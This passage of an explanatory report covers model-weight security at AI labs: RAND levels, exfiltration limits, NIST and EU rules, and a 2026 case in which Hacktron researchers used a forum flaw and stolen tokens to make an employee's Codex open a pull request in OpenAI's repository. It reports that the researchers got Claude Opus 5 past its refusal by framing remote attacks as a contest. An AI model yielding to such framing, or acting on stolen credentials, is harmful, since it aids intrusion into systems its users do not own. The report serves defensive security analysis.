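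One remedy is for the chip's firmware to accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Another is to fuse many operations into a single program that the lab has checked for leaks, so the host never receives the intermediate results. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether either remedy will work for training and for research on a model's internals.

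### Two approvals, and use without copying

RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no way to force a change through or edit the files directly. The SL5 standard extends the rule to operations on the weights and suggests enforcing it by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person can act alone. Stolen tokens could defeat the rule, as they did at LiteLLM. Each person should therefore approve from a separate device, so that one intruder is unlikely to control both.

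SL3 also bars even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for people to keep working.

The narrowest interface is a set of functions that the security team has checked. Customers send text and get text back. Researchers who fine-tune a model can send inputs through it and receive the final layer's results, then send corrections back through the layers. Such functions are easy to get wrong. For example, a function that returns a single chosen weight would let someone copy a model with a trillion weights by calling it a trillion times.

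A more flexible option lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave it. The least restrictive option is a room with no outside connection, where people may do anything with the weights but may not bring in or take out electronic storage. RAND's example limits are 100 people for the output-limited server, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for the ability to copy the weights.

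These limits affect daily work because much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights and would not run through the checked functions. The experts also disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some said weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Better interfaces would ease this conflict, since a person who can use the weights but not copy them adds much less risk.

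### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Limits on outgoing traffic make use of the weights' size. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time it takes to leave depends on the connection:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10 Gbit/s = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1 Mbit/s = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

Most security teams cannot notice and react to a theft in thirteen minutes, but they have a reasonable chance in ninety-three days, even if the thief has defeated every other control.

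The real margin is smaller, because a thief can round each weight to four bits, which halves the file and still leaves a fairly good model. Part of a model may also be enough, because many large models consist of partly separate "experts". RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. The thief would then need only 100 gigabytes, which takes about nine days to send at 1 Mbit/s. Sending out Marin's 64-gigabyte model would take about six days, even without rounding. If small models become dangerous, this defence will be much less useful.

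RAND's example of a strict limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 110 bytes a second. (RAND gives the rate as about 100 bits a second, which is too low.) At 400 kilobytes an hour, transferring 100 gigabytes would take more than 28 years.

RAND also suggests a much looser quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One disloyal researcher would need just over eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months. RAND's ceiling for total output is 1% of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model and less than a single researcher's annual quota. A lab would have to choose between the two, and the ceiling is safer.

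From SL4 upward, hardware has to enforce the limit, because an intruder who takes over a server can change a limit set in its software but not one built into a separate device on the only cable out.

Such a limit is hard to set for a public service. Suppose a model sends its users one million tokens a second at four bytes each. The limit must then be at least 32 Mbit/s to let legitimate text through, and a device that only counts bits can't distinguish an answer from a piece of the model disguised as one. At 32 Mbit/s, one terabyte could leave in about three days, and the 100 gigabytes a thief might settle for could leave in seven hours. An intruder could use spare capacity at night without displacing customers' traffic, because the limit has to be high enough for the busiest hour. Images and video would require a far higher limit.

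Limits on each customer help somewhat. RAND mentions 100 tokens a second per set of credentials, but 10,000 fake accounts at that rate would again add up to a million. It therefore recommends looking for unusual patterns across all accounts together, including large amounts of output that no person could read. (Someone can also train another model on the service's answers, a different route that copies abilities without moving any weights.)

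Some experts who spoke to RAND thought rate limits were extremely useful and caused almost no disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different systems, because a cluster that only trains a model has little reason to send out much data, while one that answers millions of customers sends data out all day.

### A standard that starts with buildings and chips

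RAND wrote in 2024 that no lab could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, came out in March 2026. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of public knowledge.

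The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds what a particular kind of system needs. For instance, NIST's exfiltration control requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and test for it. The overlay also requires labs to put a physical cap on the traffic leaving the systems that hold their weights. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can see what is new. NIST is developing its own AI overlays, which also cover model weights.

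The draft covers 43 controls, 14 of which concern purchasing and suppliers. It is limited to work that has to start years ahead, so it includes little on passwords or software updates. A chip's security features, for example, have to be in the design before it is made, and a building is hard to shield once it is full of computers. Later versions are to add the remaining controls, drawing on existing US government rules for sensitive systems.

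The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. It can link several sites through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Software can access the most sensitive weights only in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave sits in a single building, and data that exceeds its limit on outgoing traffic has to leave on encrypted disks.

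The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and pairs of interlocking doors that let people in a few at a time. Shielded racks around the enclave's computers must reduce radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. Only people in the most closely vetted of five tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

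Similar rules apply to code. The lab must test and sign it before it runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the network, where unreviewed code is allowed in confined environments. The Task Force mainly has in mind a lab whose models do much of its research, and this arrangement suits such a lab better than a company serving the public.

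The draft also goes beyond RAND's report by covering tampering, research code, and data going into and out of models. Incoming data must stay in a separate area until it is screened, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening won't catch a sophisticated attacker. They also leave open whether SL5 is possible without government vetting of staff, since a private company can't investigate its employees as a government can. For now, a lab's own security chief would certify its buildings, and they ask whether that certification would be meaningful.

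### What laboratories promise

Labs publish few details of their security, partly for good reason. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security measures, which it said were aimed chiefly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. That aim is close to the purpose of SL3. Anthropic said the measures included requiring two people to approve access to model weights and limiting traffic out of the systems that hold them, but outsiders can't check how tight the traffic limit is or how many copies of the weights exist.

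Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. SL2 would not cover insider threats, although an insider had already taken Google's chip documents. Nevo also wrote that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measure, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

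Companies may do more than they promise. In the same month as Anthropic's announcement, Thiergart gave an informal estimate, based on working with the companies, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND likewise says that most frontier developers might already be following the measures at the lower levels. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for their contributions, but notes that this doesn't imply endorsement.

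Nevo doubts that competition will close the gap. A lab that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't, and it bears only part of the harm if a theft endangers the public. A company can therefore act sensibly in its own interest and still protect its weights less than the rest of society would want.

### Whether SL5 is possible, and whether it is worth the cost

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely on whether a lab can keep out the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by such a state. RAND cautiously defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

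Thiergart also argues for a more modest goal. She said in 2025 that the effort was probably about three years late, but that labs could certainly make attacks much more expensive. This seems the better reason to start. Even if the strongest states can still get in, a lab that has tried to stop them will be harder for everyone else to steal from, and a state that has to spend more on each theft can attempt fewer.

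Nevo proposes full-scale secure data centres, owned by the government and run with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Smaller pilot sites would come first and would run finished models but not train them from scratch.

Labs may find slower research harder to accept. Any new code for a repair like those in Marin's training run would have to be tested and signed before it could run in a weight enclave. A lab that trains one model across several sites would have to move large updates by disk, or perhaps stop training that way. Thiergart adds that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its engineers are not US citizens, and that few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. She considers the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes too costly for labs to copy.

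Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. This preparation doesn't in itself slow research, but it costs money, and the security features in a chip or building may be the wrong ones by the time a lab needs them.

Another objection is that securing a model's weights protects its capabilities only temporarily. If openly released models reach the same ability a few months later, a thief gains only a few months' lead. Sytsma (2026) argues more generally in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper as chips and methods improve and knowledge spreads. RAND accepts the objection in the extreme case, where the developer has published the weights and guarding a particular copy serves no purpose.

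This is a good argument for relaxing protection as a model ages, but a weaker one against protecting the newest models. A few months may matter a lot if the model can help design weapons or speed up the development of its successor. A thief who takes an unreleased model can also use it in the time before its release. A lab can't practically build a shielded data centre for six months' use, so it has to expect a series of models worth protecting.

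Thiergart answers the objection by pointing to the risk of sabotage. Evenly matched rivals have less to steal from each other but more reason to damage each other's work, and a lab whose models do much of its research might never make up the lost time. The argument is persuasive, but it supports only some of the measures. Signed code, two approvals and vetted suppliers make sabotage harder, while a cap on outgoing traffic does not stop an attacker from altering the weights in place.

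## Outside researchers reach OpenAI's code repository, 2026

An SL5 lab would keep its model weights on a network with no outside connection. Source code is harder to isolate because engineers and their coding agents use it all day. On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a start-up that sells AI-assisted security testing, used OpenAI's public discussion forum to reach OpenAI's main internal repository. They reported the problem the same day, but then took a further step that OpenAI's rules appear to forbid.

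### From an uploaded picture to a pull request

OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, discussion software whose maker also hosts the site. Members can sign in with the OpenAI account they use for ChatGPT. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini suspected that controlling the forum would let them use this shared login to gain further access. They already knew that Discourse's own code was hard to attack, so they looked at its dependencies.

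Discourse's usual tool for checking uploaded images could not read the HEIF format, so Discourse passed HEIF files to another program, which relied on the libheif library. A malformed image could make libheif write outside the memory set aside for it, and a carefully built one could make the server run an attacker's code. The researchers used this flaw to take control of the forum's server.

The server held members' sign-in tokens, including some OpenAI employees' tokens. These tokens also worked on ChatGPT and Codex, and one employee had connected Codex to the company's GitHub account. The researchers told that employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's monorepo, a single repository that holds the code of many projects. Nobody accepted the request, which would have added the words "Hacktron AI Team PoC" and links to two researchers' X accounts to a documentation file, according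 to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished as *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*.

People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds methods for making models faster and more efficient, the sort of know-how that RAND wants labs to compartmentalise. They did not think it contained model weights.

Hacktron says it proved its access without looking at internal code. OpenAI's review of GitHub found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes. Both statements could be true, because Codex has to read part of a repository to prepare a change, even if the person prompting it sees none of the contents.

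The order of events matters for judging the researchers' conduct. Hacktron gives these times:

| 25 July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:00–06:00 | The researchers take control of the forum's server |
| 08:00–10:00 | They report the flaw through Bugcrowd, the platform that handles OpenAI's bounties |
| 13:30–15:30 | They use an employee's account to open the pull request, update their report and stop |
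| 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |

Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, dates the work to 23 and 24 June. This is a month too early, because the article also says Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 during the work, and that release was on 24 July. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* also gives a July date, the 25th, from the team's own post on X. The Journal's wording seems to place the release on 23 July, a day early.

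Hacktron's post gives 10:00 as the time when the researchers found that their attack worked on a test forum, which would be hours after they had used it on OpenAI. The order makes sense if that is Indian time, since 10:00 in India is 04:30 UTC.

### The missing fix, the shared login and the employee's account

Libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before. Deutscher blames Discourse for not adopting the patch, but the developers had not described the change as a security fix or obtained a CVE number, the public identifier for a known flaw. A dependency scanner would therefore not have flagged the old code. Discourse's software image took libheif from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, which was still supplying that code. Debian published a security update for Debian 13 on 8 August, two weeks after the break-in.

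Discourse could have taken each new libheif release directly from the developers, but doing this for every library is a lot of work. Isolating the picture converter is a better remedy because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw. If the converter runs in a sandbox that holds no tokens and can't reach the rest of the server, an attacker who takes it over gains very little. Discourse added a sandbox within days. Sandboxes can fail, and Hacktron says AI models helped it get past similar restrictions at other companies.

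Crashes in the converter could also have revealed the attack. Across its wider campaign, Hacktron sent thousands of pictures to companies and repeatedly crashed the software that processed them. It knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed.

The shared login, known as single sign-on, was the more serious failure. Single sign-on lets people use one account for many services, so they don't have to invent a weak password for each. But a token issued for a public forum should give access only to that forum. The login system can name the intended service in each token so that every other service can reject it. OpenAI took a similar approach, narrowing the permissions on the forum's tokens and revoking the affected ones.

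Fixing libheif alone would not have solved this problem because, as Hacktron points out, a break-in at any other service that used the same login would have given attackers the same access. Customers who had signed in to the forum were also at risk, and some of them may have connected their ChatGPT accounts to email or Slack.

The last failure was that one employee's account gave access to so much code. Code review worked, since nobody merged the change, but it doesn't stop an intruder from reading code. OpenAI could have restricted the connection between Codex and its repository to company-managed devices and required a physical key, so that a token copied from the forum's server would have been useless there. Limiting each employee to the code their project needs would have reduced the loss further, but GitHub grants read access to a whole repository at a time, so OpenAI would have had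 to move its most sensitive code out of the monorepo into separate repositories.

A pull request can also start jobs on a build server, as the researchers' request did at PyTorch. Hacktron's edit to a documentation file did not test what an intruder might have reached through such jobs.

### What the AI models did, and what the attack cost

Claude Opus 4.8 found that Discourse's copy of libheif lacked certain security fixes. The model then wrote an attack that worked only after the researchers had switched off address space layout randomisation (ASLR). ASLR puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to aim. Opus 4.8 failed to get past ASLR in several more sessions.

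Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening. It produced a working attack for a Mac within three hours and had adapted it to the kind of server Discourse uses by morning. It then worked unattended until the attack also succeeded against a hosted forum that Hacktron had set up for itself. Opus 5 had refused to write attacks on remote servers, so the researchers made theirs look like part of a hacking contest. The Journal reports that they also had a special version of Opus 4.8 for qualified security practitioners.

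This suggests that Opus 5 was better at the task, but the comparison wasn't controlled. When Opus 5 arrived, the researchers already had a partly working attack and knew where earlier attempts had failed. A fairer test would give both models the same starting material and many attempts each. Hacktron does report a second jump in performance later in the campaign, from Opus 5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on targets it knew almost nothing about except that they had the flaw.

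The break-in at OpenAI took a few days of an agent's time and a few hours of the researchers'. The whole campaign, which also covered Slack and Meta, lasted two months and cost less than $3,000 in model fees. That figure leaves out the people. If all three researchers had worked full-time for $10,000 a month each, their pay would have been:

3 people × 2 months × $10,000 = $60,000

On that assumption, labour cost at least 20 times as much as the models. Adapting the attack to another company cost less, since it usually took only a day or two. Before AI models could do this work, each new target would probably have taken much more of an expert's time. Joshua Saxe of Abundant Security told the Journal that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such bugs. The security firm ThreatDown says criminals can now buy access to accounts that, like Hacktron's, have fewer restrictions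 on hacking, for as little as $800.

One campaign can't show how far the cost of attacks has fallen in general. Hacktron sells this kind of testing, so it has a reason to publicise its successes, and its targets shared the same flawed library. A company that had isolated its image converter well might have cost far more to break into. The researchers also chose the targets and guided the work. Financial Express' *Researchers use Anthropic’s Claude to find security flaws in OpenAI* similarly says the case does not establish that Claude can breach a sophisticated company by itself.

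Defenders can use the same models. After this break-in and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face earlier in July, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said these engineers found and fixed a number of serious issues. India TV News' *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* reports that they used Codex to reproduce reported bugs and write patches. Faster patching helps only if the patches reach the machines that need them, and libheif's patches had not reached Discourse after about a year.

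### Did the researchers have permission?

OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, explicitly excluded the forum. In a comment printed in Hacktron's timeline, OpenAI says its $6,500 award was for the finding on its own side and not for "the actions against Discourse". That comment contradicts Financial Express, which calls the work "an authorised security assessment", and NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI*, which says it was part of the bounty programme.

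An exclusion like this is easy to misjudge from the web address alone. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* of April 2023 covered internet-facing systems that OpenAI operates, and gave openai.com and its subdomains as examples. The forum has an openai.com address but runs on Discourse's machines. Whatever the policy covered, OpenAI could not have authorised an attack on another company's server, so the researchers also needed Discourse's permission.

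Using the employee's account is a clearer problem, because under the bounty rules OpenAI had published on Bugcrowd before the break-in, researchers may use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises otherwise. If a flaw exposes confidential data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete any copies. Under the 2023 policy, account takeover was also out of scope, and researchers were to ask before going further if they were unsure.

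Hacktron's researchers reported the flaw about three hours after entering the forum. They took over the employee's account at least three and a half hours after that report, before OpenAI had confirmed a fix. Their timeline records no permission for this. On a plain reading, they broke the rule about other people's accounts, though they did no apparent damage.

Hacktron opened the pull request to demonstrate the practical impact, much as Stawinski and Khan did at PyTorch. A pull request in the monorepo is much harder to dismiss than a claim that somebody could open one. Hacktron chose a harmless edit, and contacted friends at OpenAI directly so that the report would not sit unread.

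The researchers had already confirmed that the flaw reached across OpenAI's products when they sent the first report. They could have shown the rest with their own ChatGPT account, by using its forum token to make Codex open a pull request in a repository they owned. OpenAI could then have looked up which employees had connected Codex to internal code. OpenAI already has a similar rule in a separate programme covering misuse of its AI products. Any account used as a victim must be the researcher's own test account, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

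OpenAI thanked the researchers and paid $6,500, the top of its published range for a single flaw, though the same rules allowed up to $20,000 for exceptional cases. It has since announced a partnership with Hacktron. Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*, says the partnership will prioritize connections with third-party services, where this attack began. In November OpenAI also said it would pay more than four times as much as before for critical findings, but didn't publish the amounts. None of this gives researchers permission in advance. In its 2023 policy, OpenAI promised not to sue over "accidental, good faith violations", but a deliberate account takeover would be hard to call accidental, so another team that did the same could be received less well.

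In an authorised exercise, OpenAI and Discourse would have agreed in writing to the attack on the forum. OpenAI could have provided a test employee's account and a dummy repository, so that the testers could prove access without involving a real person's login or real code. The testers would also have known how to handle other members' tokens and whom to call when they found them.

Authorisation would not have helped much if the exercise had excluded the forum, as the bounty programme did. OpenAI could still have tested its login without touching Discourse's server, by giving testers a forum token from a test account and asking them to find out what else it gave access to. The testers could then have found the most serious of the three failures without a flaw in libheif or help from Claude.

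## What standards and laws require: NIST SP 800-218A and the EU code of practice

OpenAI wrote the rules that Hacktron appears to have broken, and labs also decide most of the details of their own security, but governments have begun to set expectations. In the United States, NIST publishes advice that private labs may ignore. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers that don't.

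### What NIST adds for AI

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a general list of practices for writing software securely, each divided into tasks. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing well-secured software and responding to vulnerabilities. The framework describes the results an organisation should achieve but lets the organisation choose how to achieve them.

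SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, July 2024), adapts version 1.1 of the framework to AI. It keeps most of the general tasks, adds new ones on data, weights and monitoring, and gives each task a priority. It covers the work from collecting data to evaluating a model and building it into other software. It doesn't cover running the finished system, so a lab needs other guidance for the machines that run its models for customers.

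These tasks bear most directly on the pipeline:

| Task | Priority | What NIST adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to code (PS.1.1) | High | Give weights, pipelines and reward models the same protection; allow only indirect access to weights |
| Protect training and test data (PS.1.2) | High | Monitor continuously for leaks and changes |
| Protect weights (PS.1.3) | High | Keep them apart from training data; add encryption, signatures, approval by several people or isolated networks according to the risk |
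| Examine data before use (PW.3.1) | High | Verify its origin and integrity, and look for poisoning |
| Record where data came from (PW.3.2) | Medium | List the data whose origin is unknown |
| Test the model and its code (PW.8) | High | Choose among methods that include penetration testing and red teaming; test again after retraining or adding data sources |
| Archive each release (PS.3.1) | Low | Track versions of the data-processing tools and document the whole training process |
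| Use safe build tools (PW.6.1) | Low | Consider file formats that leave less room for malicious content |

NIST SP 800-218A recommends storing reward models, which score another model's answers during training, separately from other models and data. This makes sense because an intruder who alters the scores can change what the trained model learns.

The profile is stricter on model weights than its voluntary status might suggest. Its provision for allowing only indirect access is close to RAND's rule for SL3. A stricter item reads "Consider preventing all human access to model weights", but "consider" marks a suggestion that is weaker than a recommendation. Even the recommendations are optional. Booth and colleagues call the profile a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect each organisation to adapt or omit items according to its risks and costs.

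Some of NIST's priorities look wrong in light of later evidence. It ranks searching data for poison above recording where the data came from. Reading documents at random rarely finds poison in a web-scale dataset, while a record of sources lets a lab check each new source and trace a bad one afterwards. NIST also gives low priority to archiving tools and training records, which a lab would need to trace a bad source.

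NIST also gives the choice of model file format a low priority, asking developers only to "consider" it, but it deserves a stronger recommendation. NIST gives a high priority to scanning models obtained from others, but static scanners miss some malicious pickle files. Safetensors files avoid this problem because they contain no code to run.

The profile also recommends scanning all models for backdoors. No feasible test can find every backdoor, so a lab reporting honestly would list the triggers and behaviours it tested for. A negative result alone doesn't show how thorough the scan was.

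### A newer draft that leaves weights to the profile

In December 2025, NIST published a draft of the next version of its general framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), which adds two practices. Under the first, a producer plans how to keep improving security, for instance by changing tools after an incident. Under the second, a producer should test updates, release them in stages and be able to undo them. The draft also suggests letting customers control when they install updates, which would suit labs that wait a day before accepting new packages.

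The draft's practice on protecting code has no separate tasks for training data or weights, so labs would still need the 2024 profile for those. NIST planned to finish the new version by 31 March 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework*, still listed version 1.1 and SP 800-218A as final when NIST updated it on 13 April.

### What evidence of compliance could look like

NIST SP 800-218A recommends that organisations set up their tools to produce evidence of secure practice as they run. One example is signed confirmation of where a training dataset came from and that nobody has changed it. This evidence is better than a report written for an audit because the tool records events as they happen.

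The practice on protecting code is a good one to try this on, since the December draft gives examples of how to meet it. They include linking every change to an individual account, signing commits, having the code's owner approve other people's changes, and signing finished programs. A lab could support each claim with a record, and a reviewer could then test it:

| The lab's claim | Record | Test |
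|---|---|---|
| Only people and programs that need this code can open it | Accounts and permissions, with a reason for each | Log in as a test employee from another project and try to open it |
| The repository links every change to an account | Change history with signed commits | Submit an unsigned commit and see whether the repository refuses it |
| The owner approves other people's changes | Approval log, and the history of the branch's settings | Try to merge a harmless change without approval |
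| Nobody has altered the released program | Signed list of file hashes | Alter one byte in a copy and see whether the installer rejects it |

The history of the settings matters because someone may have tightened a rule just before an audit. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule shortly before the October 2026 attack.

That attack also shows that a complete log can mislead an auditor. The log would have shown the two engineers' accounts that the rule required, but not that one attacker controlled both. A better test would be to give someone one engineer's laptop and session and ask them to publish a release without anyone else's help.

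The profile also tells organisations to document what their secure practices don't cover. Booth and colleagues expect such gaps because a model's final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that shaped them. A list of exceptions is useful evidence, since a lab that claims to have none has probably not checked thoroughly.

### The AI Act's duty and the voluntary code

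The EU's security duty applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a legal category for models that could cause large-scale harm. This category covers the most advanced models on the EU market. The people who led the drafting of the code's security chapter named OpenAI's o3 as an example in a 2025 statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

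The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats. It doesn't detail how to provide that protection. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, describes one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, but a company that hasn't must still meet the Act's requirements by other means. Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

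Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Each company sets a security goal that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is roughly the range of attackers in RAND's SL3. Companies must also consider any other attackers they expect, so the code leaves more to their judgement when the attacker is a state. The required minimum covers the kinds of attacker behind the theft of Mistral's repositories and Linwei Ding's uploads.

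ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the protection must last for the model's whole lifecycle and prevent unauthorised release, access and theft. It therefore has to start before the model goes on sale, when a thief would gain the longest lead. A template for company frameworks by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists measures such as encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored staff access and guarding against insiders.

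The measures for protecting weights don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download. This exception avoids wasted effort, but a model's protection can lapse as open models improve. A lab should check more than benchmark scores before relying on the exception, because two models with similar overall scores may differ greatly in one dangerous skill.

The code also requires companies to have outside evaluators examine their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. These evaluations examine what the model does, so a regulator needs separate evidence, from penetration tests or security reviews, on whether somebody could copy the weights.

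Much of the code concerns documents. Each signatory writes a safety and security framework and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must outline the protections the company will add as its models become riskier. The company reassesses the framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests it is inadequate. The reassessment must list any times the company failed to follow the framework, with the reasons.

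The last requirement could be the most useful of these because a list of failures records what happened, while a framework mostly describes intentions. Companies have an incentive to keep the list short, but they would struggle to explain leaving out a failure if the AI Office later learned about it.

### The first binding requests

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations, the monitoring of models after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related risks. The other covered copyright and training data.

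Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 9 October 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies to its requests, which are not findings that a company broke the law. عرب 48 reports that more than 30 companies had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests, and dpa gives it for both subjects together. Mondaq's account is the most detailed and probably right, so the number of companies questioned about security is unclear.

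The Commission's requests for information are binding, and it can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. If the information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. An evaluation would help answer questions about the model's behaviour, but it may reveal little about a badly protected build server.

Poor security measures can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

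€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. That would pay for a lot of security work, but a company will also consider how likely the Commission is to discover a weakness and penalise it.

### California and New York

American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe particular controls or require an independent audit of them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports.

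SB 53's reporting rules leave a gap for security. Under the law, stolen or altered weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model, the lab might have nothing to report under that clause, even though the authorities could help most in the first few days after the theft.

The Californian and European requirements overlap enough for a company to cover both in one document. A later version of METR's template marks which parts come from SB 53 and which from the EU code. This saves work, but it could encourage companies to copy general wording that fits every law and commits them to very little.

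### Paperwork and protection

A company can have excellent security documents and still have poor security. An auditor who read only the policies at LiteLLM and OpenAI would have approved of both companies, but attackers reached each one before it had finished a fix it had already chosen. LiteLLM had flagged its leaked master key for revocation but had not yet revoked it, and OpenAI had not finished applying a setting that would have kept out the TanStack malware.

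Writing and checking documents also takes security staff away from other work. If a lab has 20 security engineers and each spends one day a week on compliance, it loses the equivalent of four engineers. The loss is proportionally larger for small developers, and the code allows them simpler ways to comply.

The case for these rules is that they penalize companies for promising security and not providing it. A company that falsely tells the AI Office that two people approve every copy of its weights can be fined, but it risks much less by making the same claim in a blog post. Security teams may benefit too, because a legal duty gives them an argument when another department wants to release a model before they have finished testing it. Fines also narrow the gap Nevo described between a lab's own interest in security and the public's.

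CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's security chapter as a minimum standard that may influence practice worldwide. That seems a fair description. A minimum standard can make a careless company encrypt its weights and record who copies them, but it will do less for a company that already does both and is trying to keep out a well-funded state.

The objection about paperwork is therefore mostly about what regulators ask for. Records are valuable when a test could prove them wrong, and when investigators can use them after a break-in. The code makes the second point, warning that companies may lose or overwrite important information before they realise an incident has happened. A policy document without test results is much less valuable.

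Regulators who collect such evidence also create a new target, because a full account of a lab's defences and their failures would help an attacker choose where to start. The code requires the AI Office to treat the information as confidential, but the office still has to store it securely. It can reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the lab and keeping only its conclusions. It could start by asking when testers last made an authorised attempt to steal the lab's weights, how far they got, and what the lab has fixed since.

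## How to plan and score a red-team exercise on an AI pipeline

A regulator learns little from an authorised attempt to steal a lab's weights unless the lab chose a realistic attacker to imitate, set a definite goal and recorded each step. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* describes the basic process. Testers plan, look for weaknesses, attack and report, and they look for weaknesses again whenever an attack gives them new access.

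The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a fuller procedure, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red teaming). Central bankers wrote it for finance and updated it in February 2025 to match DORA, an EU law that requires some financial firms to undergo such tests, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025). TIBER-EU itself is voluntary, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that organisations outside finance can use it too.

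### Two exercises on AI systems

Labs publish very little about authorised attacks on their own pipelines, so planners have few examples to learn from. One of the most useful is *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Over two weeks, AISI staff used AI models to attack a staging copy of the platform its researchers work on. The copy had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The simulated attacker started with a researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

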